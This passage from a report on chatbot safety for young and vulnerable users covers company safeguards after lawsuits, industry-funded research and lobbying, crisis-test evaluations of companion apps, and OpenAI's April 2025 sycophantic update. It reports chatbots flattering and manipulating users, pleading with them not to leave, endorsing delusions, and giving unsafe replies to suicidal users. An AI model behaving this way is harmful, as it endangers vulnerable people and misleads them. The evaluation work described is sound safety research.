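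Announcements made on the day of a lawsuit are harder to explain that way. At the same invented rate, a company has about a 3% chance of making an announcement on a given day, and the chance that both Character.AI and OpenAI would do so on the day of a lawsuit is about one in 900. OpenAI also said it had meant to wait, which suggests that events led it to make its announcement sooner.

OpenAI probably began work on parental controls before the Raines sued, since 34 days is a short time to build account linking and train staff to review alerts. Before the suit, it had also introduced reminders to take a break. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* describes an earlier post in which the company said it was not trying to maximize the time people spent with ChatGPT. But that post came after OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of the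 chatbot in the spring, so work that began before the lawsuit may still have been influenced by outside pressure.

Character.AI made a similar claim on the day Garcia sued, saying it had invested heavily in safety over the previous six months, according to *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024). That period began in April 2024, after her son's death. How to interpret the claim depends heavily on whether the company knew of the death by then.

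The effect of a lawsuit is also hard to separate from the effects of other events around it. In late August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned chatbot makers that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to OpenAI about its safeguards, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots. On 16 September, the day Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced plans to predict users' ages. All of this happened in the five weeks before parental controls appeared. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both the Garcia and Raine cases, told Nolan that the suits were meant partly to create such pressure from regulators.

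Safeguards that come before any scandal attract less attention, so a record that starts from incidents will undercount them. Several companies had some:

- Character.AI removed pornographic content by early 2023, before anyone had sued it over a death. Tong reports that it closed more than $200 million in new funding soon afterwards, and that many investors avoid pornography, so its motive may have been commercial. The company says it never supported such content.
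- OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions.
- Google added filters for younger users when it opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023.
- Anthropic restricted Claude to adults from its public launch in 2023.

Chatbot companies have therefore sometimes acted before harm, but many of these early measures were weak. An age limit does little if nobody checks ages, and Common Sense Media rated the teenage version of Google's chatbot "high risk" in 2025. A company can also quietly adopt an early safeguard and later quietly loosen it, as OpenAI did with its rule on refusing to discuss self-harm.

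Incidents that led to no change are also missing, as they are from histories of older safety laws. A full list of safety changes at several companies, including companies that had not been sued, would help, but companies do not announce every change they make or the plans they abandon. Internal documents from lawsuits could show when engineers began a project and whether an incident made it a higher priority.

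On present evidence, incidents clearly affected when companies made public statements, and probably which projects they finished first. Meta's deleted rules are the best evidence that a disclosure also changed what a company allowed. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the lawsuits sped up parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens, or whether OpenAI would have built them anyway.

### How the delays compare with older industries

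Chatbot companies introduced safeguards soon after lawsuits or news stories, but months after the deaths involved. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after Adam Raine's parents sued, about as long as Congress took to pass a law after the *Henry Clay* fire or the FDA to require tamper-evident packaging after the Tylenol murders. But that was 171 days after Raine died. Character.AI's first update came nearly eight months after Sewell Setzer died, about as long as Congress took to require premarket review after the Elixir deaths. The public knew about boiler explosions at once, but learned how these boys had used chatbots only when their parents went to court.

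Even that comparison makes the chatbot companies look better than they should, because Congress and the FDA were making binding rules for a whole industry. The voluntary response of Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Tylenol, is a closer equivalent. The company recalled its capsules across the United States within a week of the first deaths and later brought them back in sealed packages.

A company can also undo a product change whenever it likes. Replika restored erotic role-play to some users within two months, and Microsoft began relaxing its limit on Bing conversations within days. A change at one company does not bind its rivals either. A 15-year-old who lost access to Character.AI in November 2025 could choose from hundreds of other companion apps, many made by developers too small for a newspaper to investigate or a family to sue.

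For the older industries, the delay was also measured from the first documented warning to a binding rule. For companion chatbots and minors, a reasonable starting point is the Garante's order of February 2023, which publicly identified the danger. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat with minors 1,027 days later, or almost three years. That is less than the five years American drug law took or the ten for car standards, but Character.AI was changing only its own product.

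## The research and youth programs that AI companies pay for

Besides changing their products, AI companies have paid outsiders to study how chatbots affect people and to teach children about technology. Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI offered up to $9 million through three programs for research on mental health and young people. The freedom promised to researchers varies considerably among the programs.

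### OpenAI's mental-health grants

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), published on 1 December, offered up to $2 million to outside researchers. They had until 19 December to apply, and a panel of "internal researchers and experts" reviewed the proposals. On its application site, OpenAI (2025) set each grant at between $5,000 and $100,000. The company received more than 1,000 proposals. At $100,000 each, $2 million would have funded 20 of those proposals, fewer than one in 50.

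OpenAI suggested nine topics, including whether safeguards work when users write in slang, how a chatbot should talk to teenagers, and how it should support someone who is grieving. Research on these topics could help a company build a better chatbot. The list did not include how often chatbots make users' mental health worse, though applicants could propose their own topics.

OpenAI hoped the grants would produce research papers, among other things. But its published terms do not offer access to ChatGPT's usage records, and they leave open whether a grantee may publish unfavourable results. In late January 2026, OpenAI said it had notified the winners, but it did not name them or report any findings in that update.

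### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

Three weeks after launching ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI offered another $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) allows up to $1 million per project, ten times the earlier maximum. The topics are also broader and include how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development.

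A panel of internal experts and advisers again chooses the projects. Its criteria include whether readers could trust a project's findings, including any that reflect badly on AI companies, and how well the project complements OpenAI's own research agenda. The panel may also prefer studies of ChatGPT. That is reasonable given how many teenagers use it, but it could leave companion apps less studied, although they did much worse in the simulated health crises that JCOTS described.

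Each grantee must give OpenAI a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages publication but does not require it. The blog essay *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that encouraging publication is different from guaranteeing a right to publish. Grantees may also have to sign a separate agreement, which could grant or deny that right. Even with the right guaranteed, a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish.

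The essay also objects that the panel has no named outside chair and that OpenAI does not require preregistration, in which researchers state in advance what they will measure. The second objection is fair, because preregistration takes almost no effort and makes it harder to drop an awkward result later.

SmarterArticles makes a weaker complaint about the timetable. It argues that researchers who learn of their grants in mid-November 2026 and must report early in 2027 have time only for surveys, interviews and similar work. But OpenAI wants only a progress update by then, with early findings "where appropriate", and applicants propose their own completion dates, so a longer study is possible. The grants have produced no results yet, since OpenAI's deadline for notifying the winners was 13 November.

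### The Paris pledge

At the Paris Peace Forum that same month, OpenAI made its strongest promise about independence. It signed a charter on safer AI for children and pledged $2 million to a research network. The network belongs to an international coalition that 18 states and several UN agencies formed in July, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The charter, the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026), includes a shared commitment to independent research and an annex on how the research program is organized.

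According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the charter leaves research teams in control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. OpenAI is funding tools to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. Shared tools would let researchers compare different companies' chatbots more easily than separate studies that each use their own questionnaire. OpenAI did not mention giving the network any usage records when it announced the pledge. The program is a few weeks old and has no results either.

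OpenAI also runs a smaller scheme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It offers €500,000 in grants of €25,000 to €100,000 to charities and research institutions, according to a news item by Zhang (2026).

Other companies' arrangements are harder to compare. When Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors, it also said it would establish and fund a nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. The lab would be independent only if Character.AI could not choose its projects or cut off its funding over an unwelcome result. Anthropic gives some safety researchers free use of its models, which lets them test how Claude replies but doesn't show them what happens to the people who use it.

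### The dispute over "grantwashing"

Within three weeks of the mental-health grants' announcement, university researchers Matias and Epps (2025) criticized them in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. They define grantwashing as committing a pittance to research that is bound to fail because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs.

Their first complaint is that the grants are too small. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. Good research on mental-health harm needs large samples, access to patients, and support for participants at risk.

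Detecting a small difference in the rate of a rare outcome takes a large sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of light chatbot users and 1.5% of heavy users have a mental-health crisis in a given year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a study needs about 7,700 people in each group. A $100,000 grant would provide about $6.50 per person, which would also have to cover researchers' pay. A $1 million grant would provide about $65 per person, which might pay for an online survey but not for clinical interviews.

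Small grants are a poor way to find out how often chatbots harm people, but they can pay for other useful work, such as collecting the slang teenagers use about suicide. Matias and Epps overstate the problem when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. The largest teen grants can also exceed the typical government grant, which answers much of the complaint about size.

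The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has spent far more on community groups. It gave $40.5 million to 208 organizations, an average of about $195,000 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The average community grant was nearly twice the largest mental-health research grant. The foundation set aside another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation is a separate body with different aims, but its grants make it hard to believe that OpenAI could afford only $2 million.

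The second complaint, about data, is stronger, and the later programs have not addressed it. Matias and Epps argue that the most valuable thing OpenAI could offer is its records of how people use ChatGPT, especially since its staff have developed ways to detect users in distress. Without those records, researchers have to recruit volunteers, and people in the worst trouble are probably the least likely to volunteer. Researchers also have to rely on what the volunteers remember or agree to share.

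OpenAI has good reason to be careful with conversations about suicide, particularly those of minors, but it could still let researchers study them in ways that protect privacy. The company's economists already study usage data with privacy protections and work with outside researchers, and OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for more such collaborations in June. It could run a mental-health researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only totals, such as the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT failed to suggest a hotline. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had run the analysis properly.

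Matias and Epps also argue that weak studies delay action by adding to the uncertainty and letting legislators assume that a company is dealing with the problem. Their main example is Meta, which in 2019 announced grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. A court in Washington later found that Meta's leaders had pressed the company's own researchers to change their work to limit its legal liability. That finding concerns Meta's internal research and does not show that the outside grants delayed any law.

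Grants from AI companies have not obviously stopped legislators from regulating chatbots so far. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, eight months after OpenAI opened its mental-health program. Waiting for research would be easier to justify for rules on emotional dependence than for rules on crisis referrals.

Company money can also make research harder. Matias and Epps report from their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. A scientist with an OpenAI grant might therefore be unable to study the deaths that prompted the research. If that scientist later testified before a court or legislature, someone would surely bring up the grant.

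The strongest argument for accepting company money is that the field is short of funding. A fund that could support 20 full-sized grants received more than 1,000 entries, which suggests that many researchers have ideas but no funding. If they all refused company money, much of the work might never happen. Research done with a company's help can also produce results the company would not have chosen. For example, OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab linked heavier use of ChatGPT to loneliness.

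Matias and Epps want companies to keep paying, and to spend 3% to 5% of their research budgets on independent safety science, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson. From 1990, the Human Genome Project set aside a similar share for ethical, legal and social questions. A company with a $10 billion research budget would spend $300 million to $500 million a year, compared with the $9 million OpenAI offered over about a year.

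### OpenAI and the California coalition

OpenAI has also paid for political campaigning on child safety. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a California bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then backed rival ballot measures. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that the two had combined them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require age assurance and forbid chatbots to simulate romance with children.

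The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked children's organizations for their support. The San Francisco Standard reported that spring that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that the coalition's messages to those organizations had not mentioned OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays the findings, including one nonprofit leader's description of "a very grimy feeling". Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that at least two organizations withdrew. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after learning of OpenAI's role. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication.

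OpenAI's support for the measure was public. The company had announced the partnership in January, and its *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing dated 8 January, lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity should not have to search state filings before answering an email. News coverage could also mislead. A television report, summarized in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described the company as "joining forces with" the coalition, which makes the two sound separate.

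The omission matters because legislators treat a children's charity's endorsement as evidence that a proposal is good for children. Some charities thought this proposal was not good for children. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure. That is slightly more than the company offered for all three research programs together.

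### Google, Meta and children's brands

KSL's *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*, a Reuters investigation from May 2026, drew on thousands of pages of company documents that lawsuits had made public. Reuters found that the two companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on lessons about using technology sensibly, which reached hundreds of thousands of children and parents through brands that families trusted. The lessons mostly concerned phones and social media, but both companies also make chatbots and could easily fund similar lessons about them.

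Google promised in 2024 to spend at least $20 million on groups that promote "digital well-being", including Sesame Workshop and Highlights, a magazine for children aged six to twelve. Highlights received at least $5 million. One special issue showed readers how to make a "sleeping bag" for their devices at night. Seven parents who campaign for limits on technology told Reuters that the activity made it seem normal for children that age to own smartphones. The activity might also help children who already have phones keep them out of the bedroom.

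Instagram, which Meta owns, sponsored a Girl Scouts badge that girls earn by tracking their screen time and then creating digital content about a cause. Google sponsors a patch for lessons on passwords, privacy and kindness online. Tiffany Munzer, lead author of the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 guidelines on digital media, said the content on scams and data collection was important for families, but that companies still need to remove features that make it hard for children to stop.

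An internal Meta draft from 2018 helps explain why critics distrust these partnerships. The draft covered ways to answer accusations that social media was addictive, including an alliance in which a third party could "vouch for" the company's approach. Meta told Reuters that it did not act on the idea. It also said it had only a limited role in designing the Girl Scouts material and was proud of its work with safety experts. Google called any suggestion that it did not put children's well-being first "simply wrong". Sesame Workshop said Google gave advice before work on its materials began but had no control over them.

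Even if the groups wrote the lessons themselves, the subject suits the sponsors. The lessons teach children to manage their own use rather than explaining why an app is hard to put down, which would draw attention to the company's design choices. Tobacco companies' youth campaigns similarly presented smoking as an adult choice and left out its dangers. Reuters reported how many people the lessons reached, but KSL's coverage includes no measurements of whether they changed children's behavior.

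### The programs against the older record

In older industries, programs worked better when the funder benefited from reducing harm, someone else controlled the work, poor results had consequences, and outsiders measured the effect. For research grants, the third condition depends on what happens if the company ignores the findings.

| Program | Payer gains if harm falls? | Who controls it | Consequence of poor results or ignored findings | Outside evaluation of its effect | Evidence of less harm |
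|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mental-health grants, up to $2 million | Depends on the harm | OpenAI's panel chooses, outsiders do the research | None in the published terms | None in the published terms | None reported by OpenAI |
| OpenAI teen grants, $5 million | Depends on the harm | OpenAI's panel chooses, outsiders do the research | None in the published terms | None in the published terms | Too early |
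| OpenAI's Paris pledge, $2 million | Depends on the harm | Research teams control their conclusions | Publicity, if findings are bad | None announced by OpenAI | Too early |
| Google's lessons, at least $20 million pledged | Mostly no | Children's groups, with some advice from Google | None reported | None reported by Reuters | None reported by Reuters |
| Meta's Girl Scouts badge, sum undisclosed | Mostly no | Girl Scouts, with what Meta calls a limited role | None reported | None reported by Reuters | None reported by Reuters |

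The Paris pledge comes closest to the arrangement behind "truth", the antismoking campaign that cigarette companies funded but did not run. But a legal settlement forced the cigarette companies to pay, while OpenAI's contribution is voluntary. Researchers who depended on the money would know that OpenAI could decline to renew its support if the network published something damaging in 2027.

The mental-health and teen grants give OpenAI more control, because it decides which questions to fund. They are still more promising than the gambling industry's slogans, because outsiders carry out the studies. One of OpenAI's criteria for the teen grants is also that findings be trustworthy, whether or not they are favorable to AI companies. Google's and Meta's lessons look more like the older programs that failed. Both companies earn advertising money from the time young people spend on their apps,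 so if a lesson led children to use them much less, its sponsor would lose revenue.

Even an excellent study protects nobody until a company or a regulator acts on it. Suppose a grantee finds that ChatGPT's memory feature makes lonely teenagers more dependent on the chatbot. To act on this finding, OpenAI would have to weaken a feature that many users like and that it may want to keep for commercial reasons. The published terms of its grants do not require it to make the change or to explain why it has not.

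## Whether chatbot harms can be found before release

A company can guard against a harm before launch only if someone foresees it and can build a test that reveals it. People foresaw most of the chatbot harms now in dispute, some decades ago. Testing for them is harder, partly because the worst failures may be rare and some take weeks of conversation to develop.

### Early warnings

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in each sentence and using fixed rules to turn the user's words into a question. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that brief use of a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", by which he meant the belief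 that the program understood them. He foresaw attachment and misplaced trust, but he had less reason to worry about a program suggesting something dangerous, because ELIZA could do little more than rephrase what users said.

That danger showed up in October 2020, when Nabla, a French health-technology company, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 as a medical assistant. A mock patient asked whether he should kill himself, and the model answered that he should. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind cited the case in 2021 in a list of 21 risks from language models. They also warned that people who think of a chatbot as human may rely on it too much. Their list described the most serious harm more than a year before the Belgian death linked to Chai.

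Early studies of Replika users reached different findings. Marita Skjuve and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had befriended the app and heard mostly about benefits, as one would expect from people who had kept using it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum and found emotional dependence on the chatbot, with some users feeling obliged to look after its feelings. Some posts described the app agreeing with users who suggested hurting themselves. The Laestadius study appeared online in December 2022, shortly before Italy's order against Replika.

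In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. One of his imagined patients stays up all night with a chatbot and comes away with a plan to save the planet. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a real user, Allan Brooks, that the world's fate was in his hands.

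Researchers had also measured the trait behind many such cases. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

Some early lists of chatbot harms were incomplete. OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 covered advice on self-harm, but it treated overreliance mainly as believing wrong answers, not as emotional attachment. OpenAI included emotional reliance in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o. None of these early lists much emphasized safeguards that work at the start of a conversation but fail later.

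By 2023, self-harm, dependence and flattery had each been measured or documented in at least one example, so a company had good grounds to test for them. It would be unfair, in hindsight, to expect a product manager to know from a list of 21 risks alone which three would hurt people the next year. Wildavsky's complaint about endless hypothetical harms applies to such a list.

### How simulated-user tests work

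In a simulated-user test, a researcher writes a persona, such as a lonely 17-year-old who has started to think about suicide, and gives it to a language model as instructions. That model plays the user and writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. After a set number of exchanges, a judge, usually another language model, scores the chatbot's replies against a written list of good and bad behaviour. Researchers repeat each conversation several times because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

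This method puts nobody in danger and can produce thousands of conversations in a few days. But the simulated user reacts to what the chatbot does, so two chatbots never have quite the same conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) avoids this problem by using a fixed script of 25 user messages, mostly about chores such as cooking and replying to a friend. Five warning signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse appear either together in one message or scattered through the conversation. The fixed script makes comparison fair, but it can't show how a chatbot's replies might influence the user.

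### A crisis test of six products

The broadest recent comparison comes from Singapore's media and technology regulator, working with the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots through the interfaces the public uses. They created six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each at two stages, first thinking about suicide without a plan and then with one. They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot, persona and stage, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

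Google's Gemma model simulated the users, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the replies. GPT-5.4 red-flagged a reply for any of nine harmful behaviours, including supplying a method, encouraging a plan, agreeing with hopeless beliefs, shaming the user, and taking the place of professional care. One reply could receive several flags.

| System | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags, no plan | Average red flags, with a plan |
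|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The averages for Gemini and Claude come from adding up the study's counts for each behaviour. This method gives results that are slightly too high for some of the other systems.

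The companion apps got worse as the danger grew. Replika's flags tripled once the persona had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell by more than half. Companion apps referred users to help in 5.4% of conversations at the earlier stage and 17.9% at the later one. General-purpose chatbots did so in 82.9% and 96.7%. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika replied as if wishing her a good night.

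A chatbot could recognize a crisis and still give an unsafe answer. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, but almost as many of its conversations received five or more flags each. It told the widow that her wish to die was honest and offered to be there at three in the morning. Even the two safest chatbots received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

The scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but nobody compared the judge's verdicts on conversations with a clinician's. Two of the experts rejected the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. That behaviour accounted for about 30% of the companion apps' flags at the planning stage. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's chatbot, although Claude's better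 score suggests that any favouritism was modest.

The personas spoke in ways typical of Singapore, which may have confused some systems. Three characters also can't represent the millions on Character.AI, and one of the three was designed to be a bully. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors about six months before the tests began, so the teenage conversations probably show how its characters treat a child who gets past the age check. Still, the gap between 10% and over 75% is too wide for these problems to fully explain. A company that ran this test before launch would have found the failure quickly.

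### An inspection of companion apps

Some dangerous features can be found without a simulated user. In a May 2026 evaluation, Rauh and colleagues found 87 cases of misleading or missing information in five companion apps. They chose these apps from a list of more than 130 because they had the most users among those built around simulated relationships. Two researchers independently marked up each recording after the sign-up stage and then compared notes.

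Besides the misleading information, they counted 100 cases in which an app skewed the user's choices, for example with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. They also noted apps presenting a character as human 171 times, including 58 times in Paradot, 51 in Replika and 18 in Linky. Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 notes on erotica or objectification, and some of its characters hinted at incest on the opening screen. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, users unlock features such as more "intimacy" by reaching higher relationship levels.

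When the tester said he was leaving, Nomi begged him to stay and said it would miss him. The researchers acknowledge that this was one message in one conversation, but such a message could plausibly persuade a lonely person to stay.

The counts depend on judgment. The researchers disagreed about 12% of the entries in a catch-all category for new kinds of manipulation, twice their average rate. They also used each app only briefly, through an account registered as male, in November 2025. Replika, the only app in both evaluations, would have passed an inspection for sexual content alone, since it had only two notes for stereotypes or erotica, but it did very badly in the crisis test.

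### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) found independent evidence of a similar pattern by testing nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various mental-health problems. Risk typically built up over several turns, so a test that scored only the first reply would have missed much of it. Clinicians also rated the conversations, and their scores agreed strongly with the AI judge's, a check that the Singapore study lacked.

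The build-up may occur because the chatbot becomes less careful, or because the simulated user reveals more as the conversation continues and so gives it more chances to fail. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. It helps separate these explanations because it varied how the teenager responded within the same scenario. In tests without an instruction identifying the user as a teenager, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots when the teenager pushed back against an answer. Pressure from the user therefore seems to weaken safeguards even when the subject stays the same.

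Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave the Senate a different explanation, that safety instructions get pushed out of the model's working memory as a conversation grows (Torney 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). That might happen in a very long conversation, but it can't explain failures within 20 turns, because current models can easily hold that many in full.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and set the standard. Real use can also last far longer than any of these tests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that in two reported suicide cases the users had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million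 words.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

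OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through. OpenAI had put it through four kinds of check:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and conversation;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model;
- safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users but included questions about suicide and health;
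- an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new version while others kept the old one.

The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they complained more about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update based on the automated and A/B results, despite the testers' unease. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that decision the biggest mistake.

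The training was partly at fault. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened another reward that had limited flattery. It then tested the model in a staged release, using an A/B test that measured partly whether users liked it. A model trained to please users will do well on such a test, so the test was very unlikely to catch the problem.

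OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let problems of personality or honesty block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to give its testers' impressions more weight. A test for sycophancy was already possible in April 2025, since Anthropic's researchers had published one more than two years earlier, but no one had required it.

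Supporters of learning from harm can also cite this episode, because OpenAI noticed the error and began to reverse it within four days. But this fault was immediately obvious to users, who joked about it online. Brooks's delusions developed in May, after OpenAI had restored the old version, so the reversal had removed the obvious excess but not the underlying tendency.

### What OpenAI found among its users

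In October 2025 OpenAI estimated for the first time how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed heavily attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). At the same rates, the 1.2 billion weekly users of December 2026 would include about 1.8 million people in each of the 0.15% groups and 840,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

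No test before release could have produced these numbers, because they measure the users rather than the model. They are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults say in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product this popular will have many such users.

The estimates are also rough. OpenAI's software has to find a few conversations among a great many, and the company says it must accept false alarms to catch most of the real cases. Experts who rated replies in such conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

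ABC7 added that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, misreading another of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of the replies met its standard. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that it built such tests around cases its earlier models had handled badly. The error rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use, and multiplying it by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week would be invalid.

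### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a chatbot passes every one of *n* independent tests. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of *n* passes in a row is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p* and large values of *n*, that works out as:

*p ≈ 3/n*

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower.

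The limit matters because even a tiny rate of harm can hurt many people when there are enough conversations. OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 1.2 million users showing signs of suicidal planning each week would mean 1.2 million such conversations a week if each user had only one.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120, as many as each system had in the Singapore study | 1 in 40 | 30,000 |
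| 1,800, about as many as each chatbot had in *SAFE-Teen* | 1 in 600 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 |
| 3.6 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 |

To rule out more than about one failure a week, a company would need to run 3.6 million tests without a failure, and repeat them after each substantial update. In April 2025, a Meta spokesman estimated that less than 0.02% of what its chatbots had shared with minors over 30 days was sexual, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens*. A tester would need 15,000 conversations without sexual content to support a limit that low. If minors received 100 million replies in a month, a hypothetical figure, 0.02% would be 20,000 sexual messages.

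The rule also requires that the tests be independent and resemble real use, and simulated conversations meet neither condition. A company learns less from ten conversations with the same simulated widow than from ten conversations with ten different widows. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by *1 + (m − 1)r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per persona and stage and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *r* were 0.5, the 120 tests of each system in the Singapore study would count as about 22 independent tests, and finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%.

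Running more tests with the same personas doesn't fix the other problem, which is that researchers choose whom to simulate. They deliberately pick hard cases, so a chatbot looks worse than it is in ordinary use, but leaving out kinds of people nobody thought of makes it look better. Simulated users may also be too direct. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulations to list 23 ways mental-health chatbots fail, describes chatbots that respond when somebody states a wish to die but miss a person who wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. A company can learn the real failure rate only from a random sample of real conversations, which don't exist until people are using the product.

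### What to test before release and what to watch afterwards

Testing before release works best on common failures that show up in the chatbot's replies within a few minutes. In August 2025 Common Sense Media found that Meta AI responded properly in only about one in five conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. At an 80% failure rate, a tester has about a one in 3,000 chance of seeing no failures in five conversations. A few test conversations can also reveal sexual replies to a child's account, missing crisis referrals, gross flattery and pleas not to leave. A company that launches with one of these faults has either not tested for it or decided to accept it. Outsiders can repeat the tests after launch, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens. The chatbot failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic,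 2026).

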